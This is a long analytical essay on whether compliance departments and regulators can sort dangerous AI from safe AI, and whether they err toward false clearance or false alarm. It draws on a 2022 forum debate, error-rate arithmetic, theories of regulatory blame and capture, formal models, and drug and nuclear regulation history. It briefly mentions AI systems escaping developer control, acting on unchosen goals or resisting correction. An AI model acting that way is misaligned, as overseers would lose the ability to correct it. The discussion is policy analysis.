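# Can compliance departments and regulators tell dangerous AI from safe AI, and which way do they err?

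## The disagreement and the two questions inside it

Regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) depends on people who decide whether a particular system or project may go ahead. Some work in a company's compliance department, which checks that the company's work meets laws and internal rules. Others work for a regulator, a public body with legal power to set conditions on an activity, inspect it or stop it. Here, "reviewer" means anyone in either group. A reviewer can make a false clearance by permitting a dangerous system, or raise a false alarm by blocking or restricting a safe one.

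Critics of AI regulation have warned both that officials will approve dangerous systems because they do not understand them and that officials will stifle harmless research for the same reason. Both predictions appeared in a short exchange in April 2022 on LessWrong, an online forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk. The participants treated two questions as one: how well reviewers can tell dangerous systems from safe ones, and which way reviewers lean when they are unsure.

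### The exchange of April 2022

The background was despair about alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. In September 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on that problem, held a chat conversation with mostly anonymous invitees about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, published the transcript with a preface by his colleague Nate Soares, who put the odds of AGI by 2070 at around 85%. Yudkowsky thought the prospects looked "incredibly grim".

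Some readers asked what else could be done if he was right. One post, *What would we do if alignment were futile?*, which predates the release of ChatGPT and which its author no longer endorses, described two ways to avoid catastrophe on that assumption. One was to spend far more on alignment research, perhaps $2 billion a year. The other was to delay AGI through measures such as tighter US export controls, which the government could impose without an act of Congress. A commenter doubted that governments would restrict a technology before it had a long record of visible harm.

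By April 2022 Yudkowsky was writing about "death with dignity", and people were discussing using regulation to buy time. A commenter called Vaniver objected that compliance departments would not be able to distinguish dangerous AI from harmless AI. Yudkowsky endorsed the comment, according to a post that answered the objection. The post's author called the logic "exactly backwards", arguing that regulators and compliance departments err on the side of caution and would sooner stop all research than let dangerous research happen.

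In the sentence the reply quotes, Vaniver says only that compliance departments cannot tell dangerous AI from safe AI. The inference that they would therefore permit dangerous AI comes from the reply. It may well be a fair reading, since someone who objects to regulation on safety grounds presumably means that something dangerous gets through. But most of the disagreement is about that inference.

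The reply's author did not much care whether regulators could tell dangerous systems from safe ones, because the aim was to slow AI down. The reply proposed an AI agency modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether new medicines may go on sale, because such agencies stall things. The author argued that a slightly misworded bill, the wrong hires or an over-aggressive judge usually ends up stopping some useful activity. For example, a building code that is a little too stringent makes cheap housing illegal. If most regulatory errors push towards blocking, then a regulator with no understanding of AI would still slow it down, and vague wording becomes an advantage. The author guessed that in at least 5% of possible futures a sufficiently bloated bureaucracy would halt AGI indefinitely. The reply's evidence that regulators err towards caution was the general reputation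 of agencies such as the FDA, and it gave no example of a compliance department at an AI company blocking anything.

Readers of the reply raised both errors. One feared that established companies would capture the agency and use its approval as cover for activities that were not obviously dangerous. Another answered that wrongly approving a system does not make it more likely to go wrong, since without the agency the company would have gone ahead anyway. This is a good point about the harm of a false clearance, but it holds only if companies keep up their own checks once an official body takes over the job. A third reader worried about false alarms, because a large laboratory such as DeepMind could pay for compliance and carry on, while a small group working on safety, like MIRI, might find its research illegal.

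In a related discussion from the same period, a commenter sceptical of an AGI ban imagined an "Office of Program Approval" to which developers must send their code before running it, and asked where the office would find people able to tell "AGI code" from other code. The commenter also considered two alternatives. Lawmakers could forbid certain conduct and hire lawyers to look for violations, roughly as the US Securities and Exchange Commission polices finance, but such an office mostly catches what people do in public. Or they could rely on existing laws against killing people and overthrowing governments, but these do little about a developer who sincerely but wrongly believes a program is fine.

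The other party to that discussion thought the job was easier than it sounded. If an AGI project costs more than $1 billion, fewer than 20 firms in the Western world might be able to run one, and an office can watch 20 firms closely. The sceptic partly agreed, and suggested that a rule limiting the computing power a project may use without permission had a better chance of success than a rule that depends on a concept like "AGI". Such a compute threshold is a legal trigger set by the amount of calculation used to train a model. Officials can apply it without having to read the code and recognise danger in it, but a project's size can be a poor guide to how dangerous it is.

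### What each kind of reviewer can stop

Vaniver spoke of compliance departments, while the reply grouped them with regulators. Regulators and compliance departments do different work, and the effects of their mistakes differ in how widely they spread.

A compliance department reads the rules that apply to its company, turns them into checks that engineers can carry out, collects the test results and paperwork, and tells management where the company falls short. It can hold up a project or a release if management has given it that authority, but management can usually overrule it. Because it is inside the company, it can talk to the people who built the system and see results that no outsider has. It has no power over competitors and can do little about a project that nobody brings to its attention.

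Much of this work is checking whether a system meets a written standard, which is a different question from whether it is dangerous. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* illustrates the difference with a fictional scene. Alice, who works on a company's alignment and safety team, suspects that a new kind of model is unsafe in ways the legal standard does not cover, because Congress passed the standard before anyone had invented the technique behind the model. Her manager reminds her that the team's job is to make sure the model passes. She has already spent two months looking for problems, a colleague has spent one, and neither has found anything. The scene is evidence only of what one critic fears, but the situation is plausible. The manager is not being unreasonable either, because as far as he can tell, Alice's suspicion could just as easily be a false alarm.

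Compliance also costs money, and the burden is proportionally heavier for a start-up than for a large firm. Rozenshtein, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) discuss this burden on *Scaling Laws*, a podcast on AI and law. In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) argue that future AI systems will plausibly perform many compliance tasks cheaply and without supervision, which would ease the trade-off between reducing risk and allowing innovation. If they are right, the complaint about DeepMind and MIRI is weaker. But cheaper checks would not necessarily be better at identifying danger, because a machine that applies an outdated standard perfectly will still approve whatever the standard misses.

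A regulator is outside the company and can bind all the firms in its jurisdiction at once. How much it can stop depends on its legal powers. Under approval regulation, the FDA's model for medicines, nobody may make or sell a product until the regulator has cleared it. Under a regime of rules and penalties, a project goes ahead unless the regulator learns of a problem and shows that it breaks a rule. A regulator that does nothing therefore blocks every project under approval regulation and none under rules and penalties, so the reply's picture of an agency that stalls research through sheer clumsiness fits approval regulation far better.

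Regulators also have to know that a system exists. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, an analysis from the Institute for Law & AI, argues for such duties on the grounds that a model might be dangerous while regulators have no meaningful access to it or knowledge of it. A dangerous system can therefore escape because no reviewer saw it, even if reviewers made no bad judgements.

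### Dangerous in what sense

None of the participants in 2022 defined "dangerous", and reviewers may mean at least three things by it. A system may be open to misuse, such as helping someone design a weapon or break into a computer network. It may escape its developers' control and act on goals they did not choose, which was Yudkowsky's concern. Or it may do unintended harm in ordinary use, as when a program that screens job applicants marks down women or minorities.

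Skill at finding one kind of danger does not carry over to the others. A lawyer experienced in discrimination cases can examine a hiring tool's past decisions, compare how often different groups got through, and reach a well-founded view of whether it discriminates, yet may have no idea whether the underlying model could help somebody make a pathogen. A biologist who can judge the pathogen question may never think to look at the hiring rates. A test for either kind of knowledge would reveal little about whether the model would resist correction by its developers.

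The reply's plan was to put every concern a politician might have into the bill, including jobs and discrimination, though its author regarded those concerns as trivial next to extinction. An agency built that way would hire people who know about jobs and discrimination. It could become quite good at that work and still be unable to recognise the danger the plan was meant to address, so any protection against loss of control would have to come from delay alone.

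The danger may also lie outside the thing under review. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, studied whether approval regulation would suit frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the time, and concluded that a simple version would fit badly in several respects. One problem is that the regulated product is hard to define, which is a more careful statement of the staffing question from 2022. Another is that many actors contribute to an AI system over its life. A pill is much the same in the trial and in the pharmacy, but a model that was harmless when its developer tested it may become dangerous after another company connects it to tools and sets it to work on its own. A reviewer who saw only the first version could make a false clearance without overlooking anything.

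### The two errors in numbers

To separate the two questions, suppose that 100 AI systems come up for review and 5 of them are dangerous in some agreed sense. The base rate, the share of reviewed systems that are dangerous, is then 5%. Two properties of the reviewer matter. Sorting ability is how well the reviewer tells dangerous systems from safe ones, however strict the reviewer is. Strictness is how little suspicion the reviewer needs to block a system.

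If 5 of 100 systems are dangerous, a reviewer who can't tell which ones they are can only block systems at random. A strict reviewer of this kind, who blocks 90% of systems, stops on average 4.5 dangerous systems and 85.5 safe ones. A lenient one, who blocks 10%, stops on average 0.5 dangerous systems and 9.5 safe ones. A reviewer with some skill, who catches 80% of the dangerous systems and wrongly blocks 10% of the safe ones, stops 4 dangerous systems and 9.5 safe ones.

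| Reviewer | Dangerous, blocked | Dangerous, permitted (false clearances) | Safe, blocked (false alarms) | Safe, permitted | Share of blocked systems that are safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot sort, blocks 90% | 4.5 | 0.5 | 85.5 | 9.5 | 95% |
| Cannot sort, blocks 10% | 0.5 | 4.5 | 9.5 | 85.5 | 95% |
| Catches 80%, false-alarm rate 10% | 4 | 1 | 9.5 | 85.5 | about 70% |

The strict reviewer, who cannot tell dangerous systems from safe ones and chooses at random, stops 4.5 dangerous systems, while the skilled reviewer stops 4. The strict reviewer would seem better judged by that number alone, but also raises nine times as many false alarms. The skilled reviewer raises exactly as many false alarms as the lenient one and stops eight times as many dangerous systems.

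The general rule is short. Write *p* for the base rate, *h* for the share of dangerous systems that the reviewer blocks, and *f* for the share of safe systems that the reviewer blocks. The share of blocked systems that are safe is

(1 − *p*)*f* / (*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

For a reviewer who cannot tell dangerous systems from safe ones, *h* and *f* are equal and cancel out, which leaves 1 − *p*, or 95%, at every level of strictness. Whether this reviewer is strict or lenient, 5% of the permitted systems are dangerous, the same share as before the review, so approval provides no information about whether a system is dangerous. About 1.2% of the systems the skilled reviewer permits are dangerous.

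Even a skilled reviewer must choose how strict to be. Suppose the skilled reviewer gives every system a suspicion score, and the scores of safe and dangerous systems follow two overlapping bell curves of equal width. If the reviewer blocks systems at lower scores, so that 30% of safe systems fail, the share of dangerous systems caught rises from 80% to about 94%. If the reviewer blocks only at higher scores, so that 1% of safe systems fail, that share drops to about 42%. Both changes trade one kind of error for the other without affecting how well the reviewer can tell dangerous systems from safe ones.

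In these terms, Vaniver's claim is about sorting ability and the reply's is about strictness. Both could be true, because a reviewer who cannot sort might block nearly everything, as in the first row of the table. Being unable to sort doesn't determine whether a reviewer fits the first row or the second. That depends largely on what happens to reviewers after each kind of mistake.

The averages also make strictness look somewhat safer than it is if one dangerous system is enough for a catastrophe, as the reply's author feared. A reviewer who has a 90% chance of blocking each system, independently of the others, stops all 5 dangerous ones only about 59% of the time. The skilled reviewer does worse, at about 33%. A reviewer who blocks at random can get close to safety only by blocking nearly everything, and whether that would be desirable is a separate question.

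The share of blocked systems that are safe depends as much on the base rate, the proportion of all systems that are dangerous, as on the reviewer. With the same skilled reviewer, if only 1 system in 100 is dangerous, about 93% of the blocked systems are safe, which would look like gross overcaution. If 20 in 100 are dangerous, the figure is 33%. Nobody knows the base rate for frontier AI. Carpenter and Ezell list Knightian uncertainty, the kind to which nobody can attach probabilities, among the obstacles to approval regulation. Two observers could therefore watch the same reviewer make the same decisions and disagree about whether the reviewer is too strict, because they started from different guesses about how many systems are dangerous.

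## What theory predicts about which way a reviewer errs

A reviewer who is unsure about a system has to weigh two possible losses. Let *L* be the loss if the reviewer permits a dangerous system, and *B* the benefit that people forgo if the reviewer blocks a safe one. Let *p* now be the probability that this particular system is dangerous, given everything the reviewer knows about it. Permitting the system has an expected cost of *pL*, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*B*. Blocking is the cheaper choice when *pL* is larger than (1 − *p*)*B*, which is the same as

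*p* > *B* / (*B* + *L*).

Suppose a false clearance is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, so that *L* = 100 and *B* = 1. The threshold is then 1/101, or about 1%, and the reviewer should block even a system that is 98% likely to be safe. If a false clearance is only 10 times as bad, the threshold rises to about 9%. A reviewer can therefore be very strict because of the stakes, without being timid or ignorant.

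### A reviewer who cannot tell systems apart

A reviewer with no sorting ability assigns every system the same probability *p* of being dangerous, equal to the reviewer's estimate of the base rate. Under the 1% threshold, a reviewer who believes that 5 in 100 systems are dangerous blocks every system, while one who believes that 1 in 200 is dangerous permits every system. A reviewer following the rule could block 90% of systems at random, as in the earlier example, only if *p* fell exactly on the threshold.

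Vaniver's objection that reviewers can't tell dangerous AI from safe AI therefore doesn't by itself show whether they will approve AI or block it. To conclude that they will approve it, one must also assume that they think danger is rare or that wrongly clearing a dangerous system does them little harm. Concluding that they will block everything requires the opposite assumption.

Skill changes a decision only if it moves *p* across the threshold. Suppose the skilled reviewer from the earlier example learns only whether each system passed or failed. About 30% of the systems that fail are dangerous, compared with 1.2% of those that pass. The test result therefore affects the decision only if the reviewer's threshold is between 1.2% and about 30%. A reviewer with a 1% threshold blocks every system, including those that pass, while one with a 50% threshold permits them all.

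### The reviewer's own losses

So far *L* and *B* have been society's losses. Reviewers bear only a small part of either, and the ratio between the two may be quite different for them. If an angry industry would end an official's career as surely as a disaster would, the two errors are equally bad for the official, and the threshold is 50%. A self-interested official would then permit a system with a 40% chance of being dangerous.

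The effect is large even when the reviewer has good information. Suppose the skilled reviewer sees a graded suspicion score, with the same bell curves as before. This reviewer would block about 97% of the dangerous systems and 39% of the safe ones if they used society's losses of 100 to 1. With equal personal losses, the same reviewer would block about 37% of the dangerous systems and fewer than 1% of the safe ones.

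A reviewer's personal losses are a poor match for catastrophic risk. A reviewer can lose a job only once, whether the harm is ten deaths or ten million, and only if someone traces the harm back to the decision. If being blamed for a disaster would hurt the reviewer ten times as much as a quarrel with industry, but the chance of being blamed is only one in ten, the reviewer can expect to lose as much from rejecting a safe system as from approving a dangerous one. If AI killed everyone, the extreme case that worried Yudkowsky, nobody would be left to assign blame.

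### Blame for visible victims

The reply of 2022 relied on the FDA's reputation for caution. Critics of the agency usually explain that caution by noting that the victims of a harmful drug it approved are identifiable people with lawyers and grieving families, while most people who die because it held back a good drug never learn that the drug could have saved them. *The Food and Drug Administration's Invisible Victims* (Williams, 2018) takes its title from this contrast. In 1974 Alexander Schmidt, then the FDA's commissioner, said he could not find a single case in which a congressional committee had investigated the agency's failure to approve a new drug.

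Evidence of the two kinds of error also accumulates unevenly. An article from the Foundation for Economic Education points out that studies continue after a drug goes on sale, so doctors eventually discover a wrong approval, but a wrongly rejected drug generates no such data. Even a fair-minded investigator would therefore find more evidence of false clearances than of false alarms, and officials who know this have reason to be careful about approving.

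This explanation depends on the victims of false alarms staying quiet, which they do not always do. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* makes an exception for AIDS patients, who were organised and vocal enough to make some trouble for officials who withheld drugs. It adds that even then officials could say they were only doing their job.

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter, co-author of *An FDA for AI?*, has a broader theory that agencies act to protect their reputations. This need not make them cautious, because an agency can look heartless for blocking a good drug as well as corrupt for approving a bad one. According to *Drug Kingpin*, a review of Carpenter's history of the FDA in Issues in Science and Technology, an agency's reputation depends partly on whether it shows compassion to the people its decisions affect and whether industry influences it improperly.

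Carpenter's work on deadlines illustrates pressure to approve too readily, which is less familiar than pressure to be too cautious. He told Harvard Magazine, for *Prescription for Error?* (2008), that investors, financial analysts and patient groups start to weigh in as the deadline for a drug decision approaches, and that the FDA's main penalty for missing one is criticism. In his model, doubling the penalty for lateness could increase the resulting error fourfold or more. *Regulator Status*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, criticizes his book for avoiding the question of whether US drug regulation is too strong or too weak. That is perhaps to be expected, since concern for reputation can push a regulator either way, depending on who is watching.

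The blame model predicts overcaution if people can see the harm from a false clearance and trace it to the reviewer, while those who lose from a false alarm cannot see what they lost. These conditions hold only partly for AI. A network attack carried out with a model's help would be conspicuous, and investigators might well identify the model. But discrimination by a hiring program is spread over thousands of applicants, few of whom could tell why they were rejected. The losers from a blocked frontier model would also be easy to find, since they would include a rich company with its own press office and, if the model was already on sale, users who had been relying on it.

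Officials can more easily pass on the blame for a disaster if AI companies may release models without their approval. Few US federal agencies have the power that approval regulation requires, according to *Drug Kingpin*. But this could change. The Washington Examiner's *If the administration panics at every AI advance* (2026) reports that some Trump officials wanted the White House to regulate AI "like an FDA drug", which would make an official responsible for approving each release.

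Under either regime, inaction is safer for a worried official. *Career Concerns, Inaction and Market Inefficiency* (Borenstein, Busse and Kellogg, 2012), a study of utility regulation, describes how career worries can lead people to avoid actions that are worthwhile on average but might turn out badly. This avoidance produces false alarms when the action is signing an approval, and false clearances when it is opening a case against a company that is already selling its product.

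Compliance departments face more concrete blame, because their companies can be sued or fined. In an opinion piece for the Manhattan Institute, a think tank, one critic describes working with companies that gave up hiring algorithms that chose better than human judgement alone, because the legal risk outweighed the benefit. The critic names no companies, but the account fits the blame model well, because a rejected applicant can sue over an algorithm's decision, while someone a better algorithm would have hired doesn't know there is anything to sue about.

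### Complaints from whoever is loudest

Leaver (2007), in *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior*, modelled officials who want to do their job well and to avoid looking incompetent. The model has a regulator, a regulated firm and an outside evaluator, who might be a future employer or the regulator's professional peers. The firm's costs are either low or high, and only the firm knows which. The regulator receives an imperfect signal of those costs and then makes either a tough decision, which is right if costs are low, or a generous one, which is right if they are high. Some regulators get more accurate signals than others. Each regulator knows their own ability, but the evaluator does not.

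The firm never prefers a tough decision to a generous one. It announces in advance which decisions it will publicise, and its best policy is to "squawk" about mistakes only when the regulator has been tough. If regulators care little about their reputations, they all follow their signals. Once reputation matters enough, able regulators still do, because a tough decision that turns out to be right shows their skill. Less able regulators know that a tough decision will be checked and that they are more likely to be wrong, so they are sometimes generous when their signal favours toughness. They don't do this every time, because the evaluator would then treat any tough decision as proof of ability, and they would want to be tough too.

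In this model, poor sorting ability biases regulators if only one kind of mistake attracts public criticism, and the direction of the bias depends entirely on which kind. If the firm instead exposed mistakes that were too generous to it, the less able regulators would become too tough. If every mistake became public, or none did, the bias would disappear. The same ignorant reviewer could therefore err in either of the ways predicted in 2022, depending on its critics.

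Leaver tested the idea on the US state commissions that regulate electricity prices. A commissioner with a long term has less reason to worry about the next job, so should be more willing to open a price review when a utility's costs are falling. Leaver reasoned that bribery would produce the opposite pattern, because a firm can more easily corrupt an official who stays longer. Longer terms were associated with more reviews when costs were falling, and each extra year of term was associated with a saving of about $20 per household per year. Leaver (2009), writing later in the *American Economic Review*, also rejected the bribery explanation and favoured fear of criticism. The test is indirect, because it uses length of term as a proxy for how much commissioners care about their reputations.

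AI closely fits one of Leaver's assumptions, because a developer knows far more about an unreleased model than any regulator does and can complain in detail about an unjustified restriction. If nobody else has seen the model, an unskilled regulator who wants to avoid complaints will lean towards permitting it. After release, outside researchers can test the model and publish a jailbreak, a way of getting it to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. People can then also complain that the regulator was wrong to clear it. Leaver expected the bias to shrink as the number of informed groups grew, though members of the public often find it hard to organise. Officials may also face complaints from both sides at once. Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* describes one such case. After the US government restricted access to Claude Fable 5 and another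 Anthropic model in June 2026, security concerns clashed with fears of losing ground to foreign rivals.

### Capture by the regulated industry

The economist George Stigler's 1971 theory of regulation is less charitable to officials. As Leaver summarises it, they want money and sell their policies to the highest bidder. To compare this theory with the fear of criticism, Leaver worked out a simple version in which the firm promises a payment for a generous decision that its low costs do not justify. Officials who take little pride in good decisions are then always generous, and the rest follow their signals. This version assumes all officials are equally able, so differences in sorting ability do not affect the result. If officials could be bought in this way, hiring better experts would not help much.

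Capture can happen without bribery. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, note that the people qualified to regulate an industry are often the people qualified to work in it, which can lead both sides to share a self-serving view of the risks. This is a reasonable worry for AI, since expertise is concentrated in a few companies. Compliance staff are in an even more awkward position, because the company whose projects they review pays their salaries.

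Regulatory capture leads to false clearances if the companies with the most influence want permission, but they may instead want a competitor restricted. The economist Raghuram Rajan describes both cases in Chicago Booth's *AI Doesn't Need One-Size-Fits-All Regulation* (2025). He argues that the United States tends to wait until an industry is large, by which time it has the money and lobbyists to weaken any rules. Europe steps in while an innovative sector is small and officials mostly hear from the incumbents it threatens, such as banks facing competition from cryptocurrency. Rajan therefore expects industry influence to contribute to too little regulation in the United States and too much in Europe.

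A captured AI regulator could make both kinds of error, falsely clearing a large developer's models and raising false alarms about those of smaller rivals. The large developer wants its own models cleared and doesn't object to expensive requirements for its rivals. The readers who worried about DeepMind and MIRI feared roughly this. Because the errors run in opposite directions, the agency's decisions could look balanced on average even though it was making both.

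### Two formal models of AI regulation

A formal model can show whether a conclusion follows from its assumptions and which assumption it depends on, but not whether real companies satisfy those assumptions or how often errors happen. Leaver could compare predictions with decades of utility regulation, whereas the two models below, which were built for AI, rest on invented numbers. However, they include companies changing how safe they are in response to the regulator, while the blocking rule takes the probability of danger as given.

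Bova and colleagues studied regulatory markets, in which the government sets safety targets and AI companies must hire licensed private regulators to check that the companies meet those targets. Each regulator chooses whether to spend money on good detection. A company sees that choice and then decides whether to take precautions, which slow it down in the race to market. In the main example, a good regulator detects an unsafe company 60% of the time and a bad one never does. The simulation has 50 companies and 50 regulators, which gradually imitate peers that are doing better.

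Paying regulators a bounty for each unsafe company they catch doesn't work. Companies behave well when the regulator is good at detection, so the regulator catches nobody and earns nothing. Regulators then stop investing in detection, and companies stop taking precautions. It works better to pay every regulator in advance and take the money back if they miss an unsafe company. This gives regulators a reason to invest in good detection even when every company is safe, as long as the payment exceeds the extra cost of that detection. One might expect many false alarms under this scheme, because a regulator loses money only by missing an unsafe company.

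In Bova and colleagues' model, no regulator ever mistakes a safe company for an unsafe one. They use "over-regulation" to mean correctly catching a company that has skipped precautions when society would have been better off letting it take the risk. They find that this happens when risks are low and skipping precautions saves a lot of time. A government agency removes more of the risk than the private market does at the same detection rate, but it over-regulates far more.

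That result depends heavily on the model's assumptions, so it gives the 2022 reply less support than it seems to. Private regulators in the model give up on detection when it stops being profitable, while the government agency always keeps its detection at full strength. An agency that lost staff or yielded to lobbying might do neither of the things the model predicts, and Bova and colleagues say they did not model regulatory capture.

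The result depends just as much on which losses the model includes. In the basic version, the company loses its winnings in a disaster and nobody else is harmed. If skipping precautions makes a company four times as fast, and we ignore the modest cost of the precautions, society should accept the gamble until the chance of disaster exceeds 75%. Under those assumptions, almost any regulator looks too strict. When the model includes harm to outsiders equal to about 20% of the benefit of having the new technology sooner, over-regulation is no longer an important concern. In the blocking rule, this added harm makes *L* larger, which lowers the threshold.

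*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models two companies and a regulator. One company develops a general-purpose AI model and puts some effort into safety. A specialist, such as a firm making software for doctors, then adapts the model and may add more safety. The two share revenue that rises with the safety of the finished product, and each bears its own costs, which rise with the square of the safety it adds. The regulator only sets a minimum level of safety, which it measures perfectly and enforces strictly, so the paper leaves out the problem of detection.

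A small example shows how such a rule can reduce safety. Suppose the two companies split revenue equally and face the same costs, with every constant in the model set to 1. Without regulation, each adds 0.25 units of safety, so the product reaches 0.5. Now the regulator requires the specialist's product to reach 0.4. The developer knows that the specialist will meet this minimum alone if it has to, because doing so is still profitable. The developer therefore adds nothing and saves its costs, the specialist adds just enough to comply, and the product ends up at 0.4 instead of 0.5. With these numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 has this effect. Laufer and colleagues prove that however the two companies divide the revenue, as long as both get a share, some weak rule aimed at the specialist will backfire. A later abstract of *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* extends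 the warning to rules that fall mainly on specialists, rather than only on them.

The reviewer in this example applies the rule correctly, yet the product becomes less safe. Being better at telling safe products from dangerous ones would not have helped, because the problem is where the minimum is set and who has to meet it. Laufer discussed the result again in a July 2026 article in Fast Company Middle East, as the European Commission prepared to enforce parts of the EU's AI Act. In that article, "weak" means a minimum no higher than the level the companies would have reached anyway. He also cautioned that the model does not measure the effect of any existing law, and the EU's Act in fact places duties on both model developers and companies that build applications.

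Stricter rules for both companies can have the opposite effect. In the same example, if the developer must reach 0.5 before handing over the model and the specialist must reach 1, the product becomes twice as safe as without regulation, and each company's profit rises by a third. Both companies would have gained from agreeing to these levels without regulation, but neither could trust the other to keep the agreement.

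## The record of older regulators: drugs, reactors, risky research and aircraft

Regulators have spent decades deciding which medicines, nuclear reactors, experiments and aircraft to allow. Their records are an imperfect guide to which way they lean when unsure because, as critics of the FDA point out, wrongly approving something dangerous leaves far more evidence than wrongly blocking something safe.

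This is a selection problem, because the cases people can observe are not a fair sample of all cases. The skilled reviewer in the earlier example wrongly permits 1 dangerous system and wrongly blocks 9.5 safe ones. A historian who hears only about disasters would record one false clearance and no false alarms, and might conclude that the reviewer is too lenient. Carpenter and Ezell point out that even regulators see less of the products that never reach the market.

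Counting stalled projects creates the opposite bias, because companies abandon many of them for reasons unrelated to regulation. Better evidence comes from working out how strict a regulator should have been, or from giving several reviewers the same case.

### Drugs

Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, took the first approach. Before a drug goes on sale, its maker usually compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in a randomised trial. A useless drug can look good by luck, so trial designers conventionally set the pass mark where a useless drug would pass only 2.5% of the time. They use the same standard for nearly every disease, however deadly.

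The paper asks which percentage would do the least harm for each disease. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in an earlier version with the same title, give the method in detail. They measure harm on a scale from 0, for no loss of health, to 1, for death. Approving a useless drug with side effects costs each patient 0.07, a figure they derive from US data on harm caused by medical treatment. Rejecting an effective drug costs each patient the severity of the disease, which they calculate as

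(*D* + *Y*) / (*D* + *N*),

where *D* is the number of deaths from the disease in a year, *Y* is the years people lived with disability because of it, adjusted for how disabling it was, and *N* is the number of people who had it. Pancreatic cancer scores 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05. Wrongly rejecting a drug is therefore about ten times as bad as wrongly approving one for pancreatic cancer, but slightly less bad for prostate cancer.

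The trial itself also does harm, because some patients take a useless drug while others wait longer for a good one. Montazerhodjat and Lo assume that half of all drugs entering such trials work, and then find the combination of trial size and pass mark with the lowest expected harm. These are some of their results:

| Disease | Severity | Americans affected | Best pass rate for useless drugs | Best number of patients in each half of the trial |
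|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 23,000 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 78,000 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 8.9 million | 3.3% | 2,028 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 23.7 million | 1.3% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 3.7 million | 1.2% | 2,414 |
| Chronic kidney disease | 0.04 | 9.9 million | 1.1% | 2,447 |

The final version of the paper gives ranges of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. Of the 25 diseases in the earlier version, the usual 2.5% is too strict for 20 and too lenient for five. Those five include diabetes and chronic lung disease and account for about three quarters of all the cases on the list, so the standard is a little too lenient for most patients. The results therefore support the FDA's critics less than the count of diseases alone would.

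The results also don't support the complaint that drug trials are too large. A conventional trial that gives an effective drug a 90% chance of passing needs 1,345 patients in each group. For 22 of the 25 diseases, the trial that does the least harm is larger than that, because rejecting a drug that could help hundreds of thousands of people is so harmful.

The model's results depend on the assumption that half of the drugs work. If only one in ten did, the same formulas would give a best pass rate of about 4% for pancreatic cancer and below 2.5% for almost every other disease on the list. Half is a reasonable guess for drugs that have passed earlier trials, but a critic more pessimistic about new drugs could use this model to argue that the FDA is too lenient.

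The model also evaluates only a statistical convention, which is one part of what officials do. The FDA has four programmes that speed up decisions on drugs for serious conditions, some of which accept indirect evidence such as a shrinking tumour. According to Montazerhodjat and Lo, the published descriptions of these programmes mention no change to the statistical threshold. By January 2026 the FDA had issued draft guidance on Bayesian trial methods, the kind their paper uses. *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes with some disappointment that the first design approach in the guidance still keeps the error rate for useless drugs at a set level.

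Evidence of false clearances comes from following drugs after approval. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) tracked all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, for a median of almost 12 years. Of these, 71 drugs (32%) had at least one safety withdrawal, new boxed warning (the most prominent kind on a drug's label) or public safety announcement, and the first typically came about four years after approval.

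Few of those approvals let through a drug that should never have been on sale. Companies withdrew only three of the 222 for safety reasons, and a boxed warning can simply mean that doctors have learned which patients should avoid a useful drug. *How safe are new drugs?* reports that 19 of the 528 drugs approved in Canada from 1990 to 2009, or 3.6%, were withdrawn for safety reasons.

Regulators could not have foreseen many of these problems. Most of the trials behind FDA approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to The Hospitalist. If a side effect affects one patient in 2,000, there is about a 61% chance that nobody in a trial of 1,000 will have it.

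But some of the problems may come from how the FDA works. Drugs it approved close to a deadline later had safety problems at nearly twice the rate of other drugs, which fits Carpenter's argument that deadlines cause errors. Speed by itself does not seem to be the cause, because drugs the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many problems as the rest. Perhaps officials decide quickly when the evidence is good and take until the deadline when it is not.

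Finding problems also depends on looking for them. Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues (2026), in *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, studied 52 cancer drugs that received fast approval from 2011 to 2020. The FDA later took safety action on 36 of them, mostly by adding ordinary warnings, and two left the market for safety reasons. The FDA acted on 12 of the 13 drugs whose makers had to include safety analyses in their follow-up studies, and on 24 of the other 39. The 13 drugs may have been riskier to begin with, but part of the gap could be because researchers were looking for safety problems. Problems in an AI model could likewise go unnoticed if nobody tested it again after its release.

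### Nuclear reactors

Critics' favourite example of a regulator that blocked an entire industry is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors. In Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), President Trump wrote that between 1954 and 1978 the United States authorised 133 reactors that companies went on to complete, but that only two of the reactors authorised since then have entered commercial operation. He blamed the NRC for guarding against "the most remote risks" without considering how this harmed the country, and claimed that its practice of charging applicants by the hour rewards delay.

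Part of the slump had other causes. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered between 1974 and 1978. Growth in electricity demand had slowed after the 1973 oil crisis, borrowing had become expensive, and many projects were running far over budget. The accident at Three Mile Island, which turned much of the public against nuclear power, did not happen until 1979. New safety regulations contributed to the overruns by forcing builders to change plants already under construction, so it is hard to say how much each cause contributed to the decline.

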